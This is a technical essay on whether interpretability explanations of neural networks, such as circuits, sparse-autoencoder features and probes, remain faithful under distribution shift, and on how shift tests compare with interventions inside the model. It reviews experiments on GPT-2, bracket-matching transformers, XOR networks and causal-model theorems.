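Rai and colleagues warn that a drop can mean a variant is harder, not that the mechanism has changed. Difficulty can't explain the failures between names and letter labels ("Person X" instead of "Mary"), because all three models were at least 98.8% accurate on both. But some of the other margins are small, and the noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for the considerable randomness in the search for circuits. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data shared 58% of their combined connections, compared with 30% to 48% for the seven pairs in the table. The models probably reuse some components across variants and change others, and seven pairs out of 136 is modest evidence that they switch mechanisms completely.

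### When the explanation's vocabulary stops fitting

An explanation that uses a sparse autoencoder's features can also fail because new inputs produce activations that those features describe poorly. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* measures this mismatch with what it calls the faithfulness gap.

Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer and $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ the matrix of their second moments. The eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues give the directions in which the activations are largest. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the $r$ most active directions for the shifted inputs, and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the dictionary of features. The gap is

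$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F,$$

the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. It is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are at right angles.

The paper proves two bounds. If the dictionary's main directions span the same space as the most active directions on the original data, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}} \|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}\|_F,$$

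where $\gamma$ is the difference between the $r$-th and the next largest eigenvalue of the corresponding $M$. A small change in the activations therefore can't open a large gap unless the $r$-th and next directions were almost equally active. The second bound concerns $L$, the extra activation (in squared size) that someone loses by keeping only the part along the dictionary's main directions instead of the most active new ones:

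$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\Delta^2 \le L \le \frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{2}\Delta^2,$$

where the $\lambda$s are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$.

Both bounds are about how much of the activation the dictionary captures. They don't establish how much of it the model uses, because a very active direction may have little effect on the output. To measure this effect, the paper removes the 32 most important features and records how far the score of the predicted word falls, relative to the fall from removing all the features.

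The table shows results for GPT-2 Small with a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. The overlap column expresses the gap $\Delta$ as a percentage, using the formula $1 - \Delta^2/2r$ with $r = 64$. On the original data the gap was 5.89, which is an overlap of 73%.

| Shifted inputs | Gap | Overlap | Output effect, original dictionary | Output effect, adapted dictionary |
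|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later web text | 6.17 | 70% | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| Financial filings | 9.79 | 25% | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| Prompts designed to cause false answers | 9.97 | 22% | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The drop in overlap is large, but the effect on the output doesn't closely match it. The original dictionary did about as well on financial filings as on later web text, even though it overlapped much less with the active directions on the filings. With a sparse autoencoder instead of a transcoder, the overlap was only about 26% even on the original data, so the assumption behind the first bound was far from true. That autoencoder got its highest score (1.13) on the prompts designed to cause false answers, where the gap was much larger than on later web text. Scores on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but these scores give little reason to treat the gap as a measure of faithfulness.

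An experiment on the last row of the table supports this. The paper's method adapts a dictionary by rotating it toward the newly active directions and then refitting it to the new activations. Rotation alone closed the gap but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone raised the score to 0.85, and the two steps together raised it to 0.96 but didn't fully close the gap. The adapted dictionary is a new explanation, so its better scores aren't evidence that the old one was stable. They do suggest that some failures under shift come from a vocabulary that can be repaired.

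### When limited scope is a fair reply

Someone who accepts premise 1 can reply that these failures show only that the explanations have limited scope. The three-step algorithm was meant for prompts in which one name appears twice, and the dictionary for ordinary web text. This reply can be correct, as E3 showed in the toy model.

The reply works best when the scope is a condition on the prompt itself, such as exactly one name appearing twice, because anyone can check it before running the model. The explanation can also still fail within that scope. For example, prompts that replace names with letter labels meet the condition, but the circuits failed under this change in both directions in all three models. That result counts against the claim that one circuit carries out the algorithm on every such prompt, though different circuits could still carry out the same algorithm. A drawback of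 limiting the scope is that the algorithm no longer explains how GPT-2 Small picks the right name when both names appear twice.

Rai and colleagues argue for a different limit, under which a circuit's scope is the set of examples that rely on the same computation rather than everything people class as one task. This is a sensible goal when searching for circuits, but it can be circular when used to defend a failed explanation. If the only evidence that an input uses the mechanism is that the explanation predicts the output correctly, no result can count against the explanation. E1 had the same problem once its scope covered only inputs where A equals B and C is 0.

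To avoid this, the author needs another way to tell which inputs use the mechanism. Rai and colleagues tried grouping examples by the connections that mattered most for each. Of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this grouping gave circuits that clearly covered different variants for four, while random grouping produced a boundary for two. On the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. How to assign a new prompt to a group is still an open question.

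Counterfactual simulation looks more promising. It tests the mechanism on a new prompt without directly comparing the model's answer to that prompt with the explanation's prediction. On the symbolic tasks, where the explanation always predicts the correct answer, the score measures how well counterfactual simulation separates prompts where the explanation and the model agree from prompts where they don't. It scores 0.997 with foreign names, which is close to perfect. But researchers can only use it if they have already found where the network stores the relevant variable.

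Suppose an explanation matches the model on 710 of 1,000 shifted prompts. Excluding the 290 failures afterward guarantees 100% agreement on the rest, so that figure is not evidence for the explanation. Now suppose an internal check, fixed in advance, marks 300 prompts as out of scope, including 250 of the failures. The explanation matches the model on 660 of the remaining 700 prompts, or 94%. Excluding 300 prompts at random would have left agreement at about 71%, so the check can identify where the explanation applies. The author should report both 94% agreement and 70% coverage, because a stricter check could raise agreement by lowering coverage.

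An author can also avoid failures by widening the explanation to cover several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the task about objects in boxes, and a circuit for the boxes task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. The mixed circuit would keep a high score if the balance between the two tasks shifted, so someone who mistook it for a single mechanism could not discover the error from its scores.

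## Whether unfaithful explanations fail under shift

According to premise 2, an unfaithful explanation loses agreement under at least one of the shifts in the test. Checking this requires explanations already known to be wrong or incomplete, which are easier to get than faithful ones. A researcher can make one by removing or altering part of a trained network and treating the result as an explanation of the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* and found that changing the inputs often made the altered network disagree with the original.

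### Simplified models of nested brackets

The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. The test was to predict closing brackets whose partners came at least ten positions earlier. The first of each network's two layers appeared to work out how deeply each position was nested, and the second used this depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

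The second layer finds that bracket by attention. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the network takes from that position. Researchers often simplify keys and queries to see what they encode, and Friedman and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- They kept only the few directions that best captured the keys and queries in 1,000 training strings.
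- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the center of its cluster.
- They left the keys and queries alone but made the network take information only from the best-matching position, which they call one-hot attention.

Each simplification produces a network that still runs, so it can be compared with the original. The comparison measured agreement between the two networks' predictions and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention patterns, which is zero when the patterns are identical.

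The evaluation used four sets of 20,000 strings. A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types, so `[]()` and `(){}` have the same structure. The first set reused structures from the training data with different bracket types. Two sets had new structures, one with strings of up to 32 brackets and the other with longer strings. The fourth had deeper nesting than the training data.

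| Test strings | Original network's accuracy | Agreement with four dimensions | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | 100% | Nearly 100% | High |
| New structures | Nearly 100% | Much lower | High |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Lower | Lower |

On familiar structures, the simplified network needed only four dimensions to preserve almost every prediction of the original. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Clustering gave similar results. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The simplified keys seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that matter on harder strings.

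The mismatch from one-hot attention was harder to detect because it appeared only on more deeply nested strings. On new structures of both lengths, one-hot attention matched the original. On the deeper strings, it was slightly more accurate. The original attends most to the right bracket on some of these strings but makes errors because it also attends to others, and one-hot attention removes that interference. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore show an improvement, while measuring agreement with the original shows the mismatch.

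Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, then simplified one attention head at a time by reducing its dimensions. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified network agreed with it consistently less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appears to copy earlier text, which seems to need more dimensions in unfamiliar languages.

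Deeper nesting in Java, however, caused no noticeable drop. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other parts of the context also help predict the bracket type. The simplified network could still use those clues, so deeper nesting exposed nothing in Java, although it had exposed all three simplifications on artificial strings. Whether a shift reveals an omission depends on which other correlations it leaves in place.

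The failures on new structures refute the claim that four dimensions explain how the network matches brackets in general, but not the narrower claim that they explain how it does so in familiar structures.

### Probes built from sparse-autoencoder features

Nobody knows in advance which sparse autoencoder features are wrong, because there is no list of a language model's true concepts to compare them with. Several studies have therefore addressed the easier question of whether a probe that uses these features keeps working when the inputs change.

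*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 classification tasks and ran its main tests on the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers picked the sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. For eight tasks, they also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes trained on the raw activations were generally more robust to these changes than the classifiers trained on autoencoder features.

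In one of their cases, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and an automated method had labeled one feature "mentions of living rooms". This feature ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label implied that it would, so testing in French revealed the error. The narrower label "mentions of living rooms in English" would have passed this test.

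Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features caused the poor results under shift. They had a language model rank the top eight features on three tasks by relevance and then dropped the least relevant. On two of the tasks this raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem seems to have been that relevant features did not respond to the new inputs.

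Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar gap when detecting harmful requests. Their shifted test used different datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Probes using about 20 autoencoder features did well on new examples similar to the training data but distinctly worse on the shifted ones, while ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse under shift, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information. A later paper, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, reports that a new training method meant to fix this weakness substantially improved performance under shift, though probes on raw activations still did better.

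These results don't show that the ordinary probes are more faithful. Smith and colleagues scored every probe on whether the request was harmful, not on how the model responded, so a request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied. A probe's stability here is therefore no evidence that it explains why the model refuses.

The ranking of methods also depends on the shift. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for autoencoder features that indicate whether a model has enough information to answer a question. On the passages used for the search, the best single features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On questions about celebrities, some single features did well and the linear probe did badly, but the same features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. The autoencoder contained good features for several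 of the new datasets, but the search on the original data had missed them. Poor performance under shift can therefore result from choosing the wrong features, even when the autoencoder contains better ones.

Artificial data avoids much of this ambiguity, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated activations by mixing known concepts, with more concepts than dimensions. Sparse autoencoders failed to recover the concepts when tested on combinations that had never occurred in training. The fault could lie in the autoencoder's dictionary of directions or in its encoder, which chooses which directions to use for each input. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that solves each input from scratch did not fix the problem, but the same method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true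 dictionary. The learned directions were therefore substantially wrong, and testing on new combinations revealed the error.

This is good evidence for premise 2, since the dictionaries were known to be wrong and did fail. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues also explain why a linear probe can fail under shift even when the model's activations contain the concept. Packing many concepts into fewer dimensions can make a straight boundary curved. If 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. A linear probe on such a model may do well on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones, and its failure wouldn't show that the concept was missing.

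### Many circuits for one behavior

The evidence so far concerns explanations that some change of input could expose as unfaithful. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list a huge number of candidate explanations, and found that a great many fit equally well.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

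A neuron from another of their XOR networks shows how one circuit can have so many readings. It is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. Reading it as a logic gate requires choosing a threshold above which it counts as "on". With a threshold of −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.321, it is on only when both are 0. These are different gates, and the choice affects how to read the neurons in the next layer. Méloux and colleagues count the resulting algorithms as incompatible. But the next layer receives all three levels of the neuron's activity, so neither gate fully describes it. Some of the 45,543 explanations may therefore be different simplifications of one computation rather than incompatible explanations.

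The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss this way because they differ in which neurons and connections they include. Each can produce the behavior by itself, but that doesn't show that the full network relies on it.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect leveled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. These results don't prove that large language models have the same problem, but they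 give no evidence that it disappears with size.

All of these circuits match the network on the inputs it was meant for. A later experiment tested whether unusual inputs would rule out some of the candidates, using an even smaller XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It compared every circuit that worked on the four standard inputs, considering only the fullest set of connections for each choice of neurons. The new inputs included noisy versions of the standard ones and values far outside the usual range, such as 0 and 10.

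Under noise, all the circuits began to disagree with the full network, but the best two still scored too close to separate. Inputs outside the usual range didn't separate them either. This network had trained on noisy inputs. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the scores were further apart, but one circuit scored better under noise and another scored better outside the usual range. On certain noisy inputs, some circuits even computed XOR more accurately than the full network, which makes them worse explanations of it.

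A likely reason is that training without noise constrains a network's output at only four points. Elsewhere, the output is largely an accident of training, and a circuit with parts missing can behave quite differently from the network. The ranking therefore depends on which region the tester picks, and the results give no principled basis for that choice. The circuits were then compared by intervening inside the network.

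### Explanations that no input can separate

In principle, the two tied circuits could still differ on some untested input. Input-equivalent explanations, such as E2 and E3 in the toy model, make the same predictions on every input, so neither more data nor a search for the worst possible distribution would separate them.

The logic-gate readings show how common such cases can be. All 45,543 are formulas for XOR, so they predict the same output on all four combinations of 0 and 1. A logic formula is undefined for an input of 0.9 unless someone adds a rule, such as rounding to the nearest whole number. If all the readings use the same rule, they also predict the same output on every noisy input. Testing on a wider range of inputs might eliminate some circuits, because a circuit is a network that can be run on 0.9, but it can't distinguish between two readings of the same circuit.

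An explanation doesn't need to have the right steps for every purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a system. To predict what the model will do with a new input, people can use any of several input-equivalent explanations, but they need the one with the right steps if they plan to disable a component or want to know whether the model worked out a particular intermediate fact.

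Simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between candidate explanations. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, it couldn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The simplest description of a network's behavior also need not be the one the network follows, unless there is some reason to think that training favors simple mechanisms. In the toy model, E2 is simpler than E3 but has the wrong steps.

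### What adapting to many shifts does establish

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. This appears to support a much stronger link between stability and structure, because an explanation that survives such shifts may also need to have the right causal structure.

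The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision, possibly after observing part of its environment, and receives a score. The decision must not affect anything else that the score depends on, which is true of ordinary prediction tasks. The environment consists of variables connected by cause and effect. A shift changes one or more of them by a fixed rule, such as "set $X$ to 1", or applies several such changes at random with given probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Its regret, $\delta$, is the best possible average score minus the agent's average score.

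Suppose the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift. Then, for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the distribution, one can reconstruct from the agent's decisions an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the score, including the causal links and the probabilities. The exceptions are environments whose probabilities take very special values. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small and vanish when the agent is optimal.

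The proof works by finding the exact mixture of shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Consider an agent that guesses whether $Y$ is 0 or 1 and scores a point for a correct guess. An experimenter sets $X$ to 1 and, with probability $q$, also sets $Y$ to 0. Let $p$ be the probability that $Y$ equals 1 when $X$ is set to 1 and $Y$ is left alone. Overall, $Y$ equals 1 with probability $(1-q)p$, so an optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when

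$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If the switch happens at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.8. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with $X$ set to 0. If the switch moves to about 0.167, the corresponding probability is 0.6, so $X$ affects $Y$. If the two variables were correlated only because $Y$ affects $X$, the switch would stay at 0.375. The experimenter can therefore use the agent's guesses to infer the direction of cause and effect, which the original correlation doesn't determine.

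This model describes the agent's environment, though, not the agent's internal steps. The reconstruction uses only the agent's decisions, so two agents that always make the same decisions yield the same model, even if one reasons explicitly about causes and the other looks up its answers in an enormous table. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy, its rule for making decisions, as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The term describes what someone could work out from the policy, not how the agent computes it.

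To apply the theorem to explanations, we can treat the explanation as the agent, its prediction of the model's output as the decision, and whether the prediction is correct as the score. If the explanation uses the whole input, the best prediction is always the model's output on that input, however common the input is, so shifting the inputs never causes a switch in the best decision. The theorem is more relevant when an explanation uses only a few features, because the best prediction from those features can change with the distribution. To adapt to every shift, such an explanation would need information about how its features, the omitted features and the output are causally related.

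A simpler argument gives a similar conclusion for an explanation that uses the whole input. Suppose its scope is a finite set of inputs, and its agreement stays above zero under every distribution over that scope. For each input, one of these distributions puts all the probability on that input, where agreement can only be 0% or 100%. The explanation must therefore be right about every input in its scope. It also correctly predicts what happens when someone changes any feature of an input, as long as the result stays within scope. This rules out E1, which named the wrong input.

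Real tests cover far fewer shifts, so they guarantee less. Suppose a tester considers every shift that makes any input at most ten times as common as in the audit data, and finds that disagreement never exceeds 5%. Then the explanation is wrong on at most 0.5% of the audit data, because otherwise a shift that made those errors ten times as common would have pushed disagreement above 5%. The explanation could still be completely wrong about inputs that the audit data never contains. Most testers try only a handful of shifts, which gives a weaker guarantee.

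Even the full guarantee covers only how the output depends on the input, so E2 would meet it. A similar argument could cover the model's internal steps only if the shifts included changes to the hidden activations and the explanation predicted how the output responds to each change.

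## Shifted inputs compared with interventions inside the model

Researchers can change a network's hidden activations directly, so they can test claims about its internal steps as well as claims about its inputs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which make it easier to see what each kind of test can establish:

1. **Association:** do two things tend to occur together?
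2. **Intervention:** does changing one of them change the other?
3. **Counterfactual:** in this particular case, would changing one have changed the other?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from the activations in one layer shows only an association, and the layer may play no part in the decision to refuse. If researchers overwrite those activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they found the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. At the third level, they would take one successful jailbreak and ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse, and the answer would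 apply only to that run.

The second and third levels are closer together for a network than for a medical patient, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims hard to verify, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed when the activation changes.

Joshi and colleagues also examined how often papers word their claims at a higher level than their evidence supports. They had a language model rate the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and the method behind each claim. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, the wording went beyond the evidence, usually by one level. In a typical case, researchers intervene on some activations and then write that a component "encodes" something or that they have found "the" circuit. Excluding gaps that rest only on such conventional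 phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Seven language models that rated the same claims agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable, since it measures only how a reader could misunderstand the wording.

### Where shift tests fit

A tester who chooses an input is intervening on it, so a shift test can support second-level claims about how the output depends on the input. If the tester changes one feature and keeps the rest the same, any change in the output must be due to that feature. Comparing two ready-made datasets is less informative, because they usually differ in many features.

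A shift test provides only associations for variables inside the model, even if the tester records the activations. The toy model from earlier computes $h = A \text{ XOR } B$ and then outputs $h \text{ XOR } B \text{ XOR } C$. A second network could also compute $h$ but never use it, and instead compute its output directly as $A \text{ XOR } C$. The two networks have the same $h$ and the same output on every input, so recording these values on any number of shifted datasets would not distinguish them. Flipping $h$ inside each network would, because only the first network's output would change.

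### Ablation and interchange interventions

Ablation, the simplest internal test, can miss real causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that tests of this kind work poorly when several causes are each sufficient for an effect. If either of two components can produce an answer alone, disabling just one doesn't change the answer.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test, because the explanation has to predict a specific new output. Researchers run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, then rerun the base input with some activations copied from the source run. If those activations hold the variable the explanation says they hold, the output should change as if that variable had taken its source value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the explanation correctly predicts the network's output.

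A swap can fail even when an explanation has the right steps, because the explanation may place them in the wrong part of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that correctly reports whether two inputs are both 1. The explanation under test is that one hidden neuron stores the first input, another stores the second, and the network then combines them. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base should change the answer to yes, but it only raises the network's output from −1.2 to −0.26, and the network answers yes only above zero. The swap fails because each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. When Geiger and colleagues rotate the activations by 20 degrees to undo the mixing, every swap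 has the expected effect.

To find the right location in larger networks, Geiger and colleagues search for directions in the activations, as in counterfactual simulation. They trained one network to judge whether two pairs of symbols were either both equal or both unequal. The search found directions for the two intermediate comparisons, whether each pair was equal, with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the model stored the identities of the two words together, with no separate representation of entailment. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out misreading what a variable represents.

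*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* used interventions to compare the two circuits that unusual inputs had failed to separate in the small XOR network. The first test set the neurons that a circuit shares with the full network to the same values in both, and measured how similarly the outputs changed. With values from the normal range, one circuit (number 34) followed the full network slightly more closely than the other (number 44). With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the neurons' responses level off at the extremes, so those values didn't help tell the circuits apart.

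Next, they changed neurons that the circuits leave out. If a circuit fully accounted for the behavior, these changes should hardly affect it. Values from the normal range had little effect, but extreme values changed the full network's output so much that every circuit failed. Circuit 34 still had the better average, but neurons outside both circuits could clearly affect the behavior.

A later test compared the circuits more decisively by swapping activations between an ordinary run and a run on a different input. Swaps inside the circuits did not identify a single best one, because several got perfect scores. With swaps in the rest of the network, circuit 34 clearly scored best. However, the test could not distinguish between versions of circuit 34 that contain the same neurons and differ only in their connections, because they all scored the same.

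### Unfamiliar conditions inside the network

In an ordinary run, every component receives signals that the network computed from a single input. An intervention replaces some of these signals, so the remaining components may receive combinations of signals that no input would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the network's usual activations for one class of inputs fill a disk of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disk's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disk, even though each coordinate is ordinary on its own. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their usual distribution. This is harmless for many claims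 if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a serious problem if the unusual activations switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, especially when that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden neurons have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Because the second neuron is always 0, the output normally depends only on the third. Suppose we run the network on 1, but replace its activity along the direction midway between the first two neurons with the activity along that direction from a run on 5. This adds 2 to each of those neurons, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. We would expect this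 output if the direction normally carried the input to the output, but the change came entirely through the second neuron, which is inactive on every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues call such results illusions. Wu and colleagues reject the term and consider the results ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They also show that the proposed test for illusions would flag the third neuron, which does carry the signal. This is a good objection to the test, but the swap in this example still supports a false conclusion about how the network normally computes its output.

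It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen then ran the search for causal directions on these models. For the three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on a pronoun task came mainly through the hidden pathways.

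At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in the unmodified models depended heavily on abnormal activity of this kind, according to their check. This is only partly reassuring, because in a control experiment the same check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-route successes for those three types of planted pathway, but at most 2.6% for a fourth type that kept every neuron within its normal range. When a search avoided the most active directions, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task in one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, also seemed to depend on abnormal activity.

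### How the choice of intervention affects a circuit's score

The same problem affects the faithfulness scores that researchers use to compare circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested the published GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with a name. The circuit had recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one in a test that replaced the activity of every component outside the circuit with an average. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the connections outside the circuit, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100%. The score also changed substantially depending on whether they averaged before or after dividing.

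They argue that the type of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. One of their examples is a small network compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the position of each character. The positions are the same for every input, so replacing this signal with the one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the positions, so the circuit has to include the connection. Both circuits are correct for the task that their ablation defines.

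Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether these scores lead researchers to pick worse circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method for the same task. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, on one task, a correct answer). Across four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the separate prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

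Most of these errors were small, and choosing the circuit with the better score lost only about one to two percentage points on average. Both measurements replaced signals from outside the circuit in the same way, so some of the reversals may just reflect differences between the prompts, or between matching probabilities and matching answers. When the faithfulness score used zeros as replacements, reversals rose to 38–44%. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the replacement, but this result doesn't establish which replacement is right, because the behavioral measurement still used signals from other prompts.

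A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the replaced signals matter. Geng and colleagues selected 100 reversals that persisted on new prompts and had a behavioral difference of at least half a percentage point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals that the full model normally supplies from outside them. In 96 cases, they found a set of restored signals that made the better circuit score higher on both the original and new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

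The search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which made a success more likely. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unfamiliar conditions contribute to these errors, but it doesn't provide a better score. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't establish that the behaviorally better circuit is the more faithful one.

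### What each test can rule out

Shifted inputs can expose errors that interventions on familiar inputs miss. In the toy model, E1 (the output equals B) did well on the audit data even with $h$ set to 0, but it failed when B shifted. Researchers had also used interventions to check the three-step explanation of how GPT-2 completes sentences, but that explanation later failed on prompts where both names appear twice. Shift tests also don't require access to the network's internals, and because they leave the network intact, their results can't come from an artificial combination of signals.

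Interventions can show that an explanation is wrong about a network's internal steps, even when it predicts the right output on every input. They can also show that the network doesn't use some of the information it contains, which recording its activations can't establish.

A failure can also mean different things in the two tests. If an explanation fails on shifted inputs, those inputs may only be outside its scope. If it fails an intervention, it may describe the right steps but place them in the wrong part of the model, or the intervention may have disturbed something else.

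### Intervening in each environment

A combined design repeats the interventions in every input environment:

1. Using only the original data, fix the explanation and the location of each variable it mentions.
2. In each environment, draw pairs of base and source inputs.
3. Copy the variable's activations from the source run into the base run, and check whether the explanation predicts the new output.
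4. Report the results for each environment separately, because an overall average could hide a failure in one of them.

Write $f(x; s)$ for the model's output on $x$ when the variable takes its value from a run on $s$, and $E(x; s)$ for the explanation's prediction. The score in an environment with distribution $P_e$ is

$$I_e(E) = \Pr_{x, s \sim P_e}\left[E(x; s) = f(x; s)\right].$$

The table shows this design applied to the toy model, using only inputs where C is 0. E2 is the claim that the model simply reads A and outputs it, while E3 correctly describes how the model uses $h$.

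| Environment and test | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit data, no swap | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| B independent of A, no swap | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Audit data, $h$ swapped | 95% | 90.5% | 100% |
| B independent of A, $h$ swapped | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the last row clearly separates E3 from both alternatives. As when setting $h$ to 0, the tester learns little from the audit data alone, because most swaps replace $h$ with the value it already had. The tester could look only at the 9.5% of pairs in which $h$ differs, all of which E2 gets wrong. With a real model, the original data may contain few or no such pairs, but a new environment can supply them.

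Taking source inputs from the same environment as the base inputs also avoids copying values that never occur there. Unfamiliar conditions can still arise, because a signal that is normal for one prompt can be disruptive in another. Looking for the mildest intervention that separates two explanations can limit this problem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) defines a related quantity, the "separation cost", which is how far an intervention must depart from an observed state before two causal models disagree.

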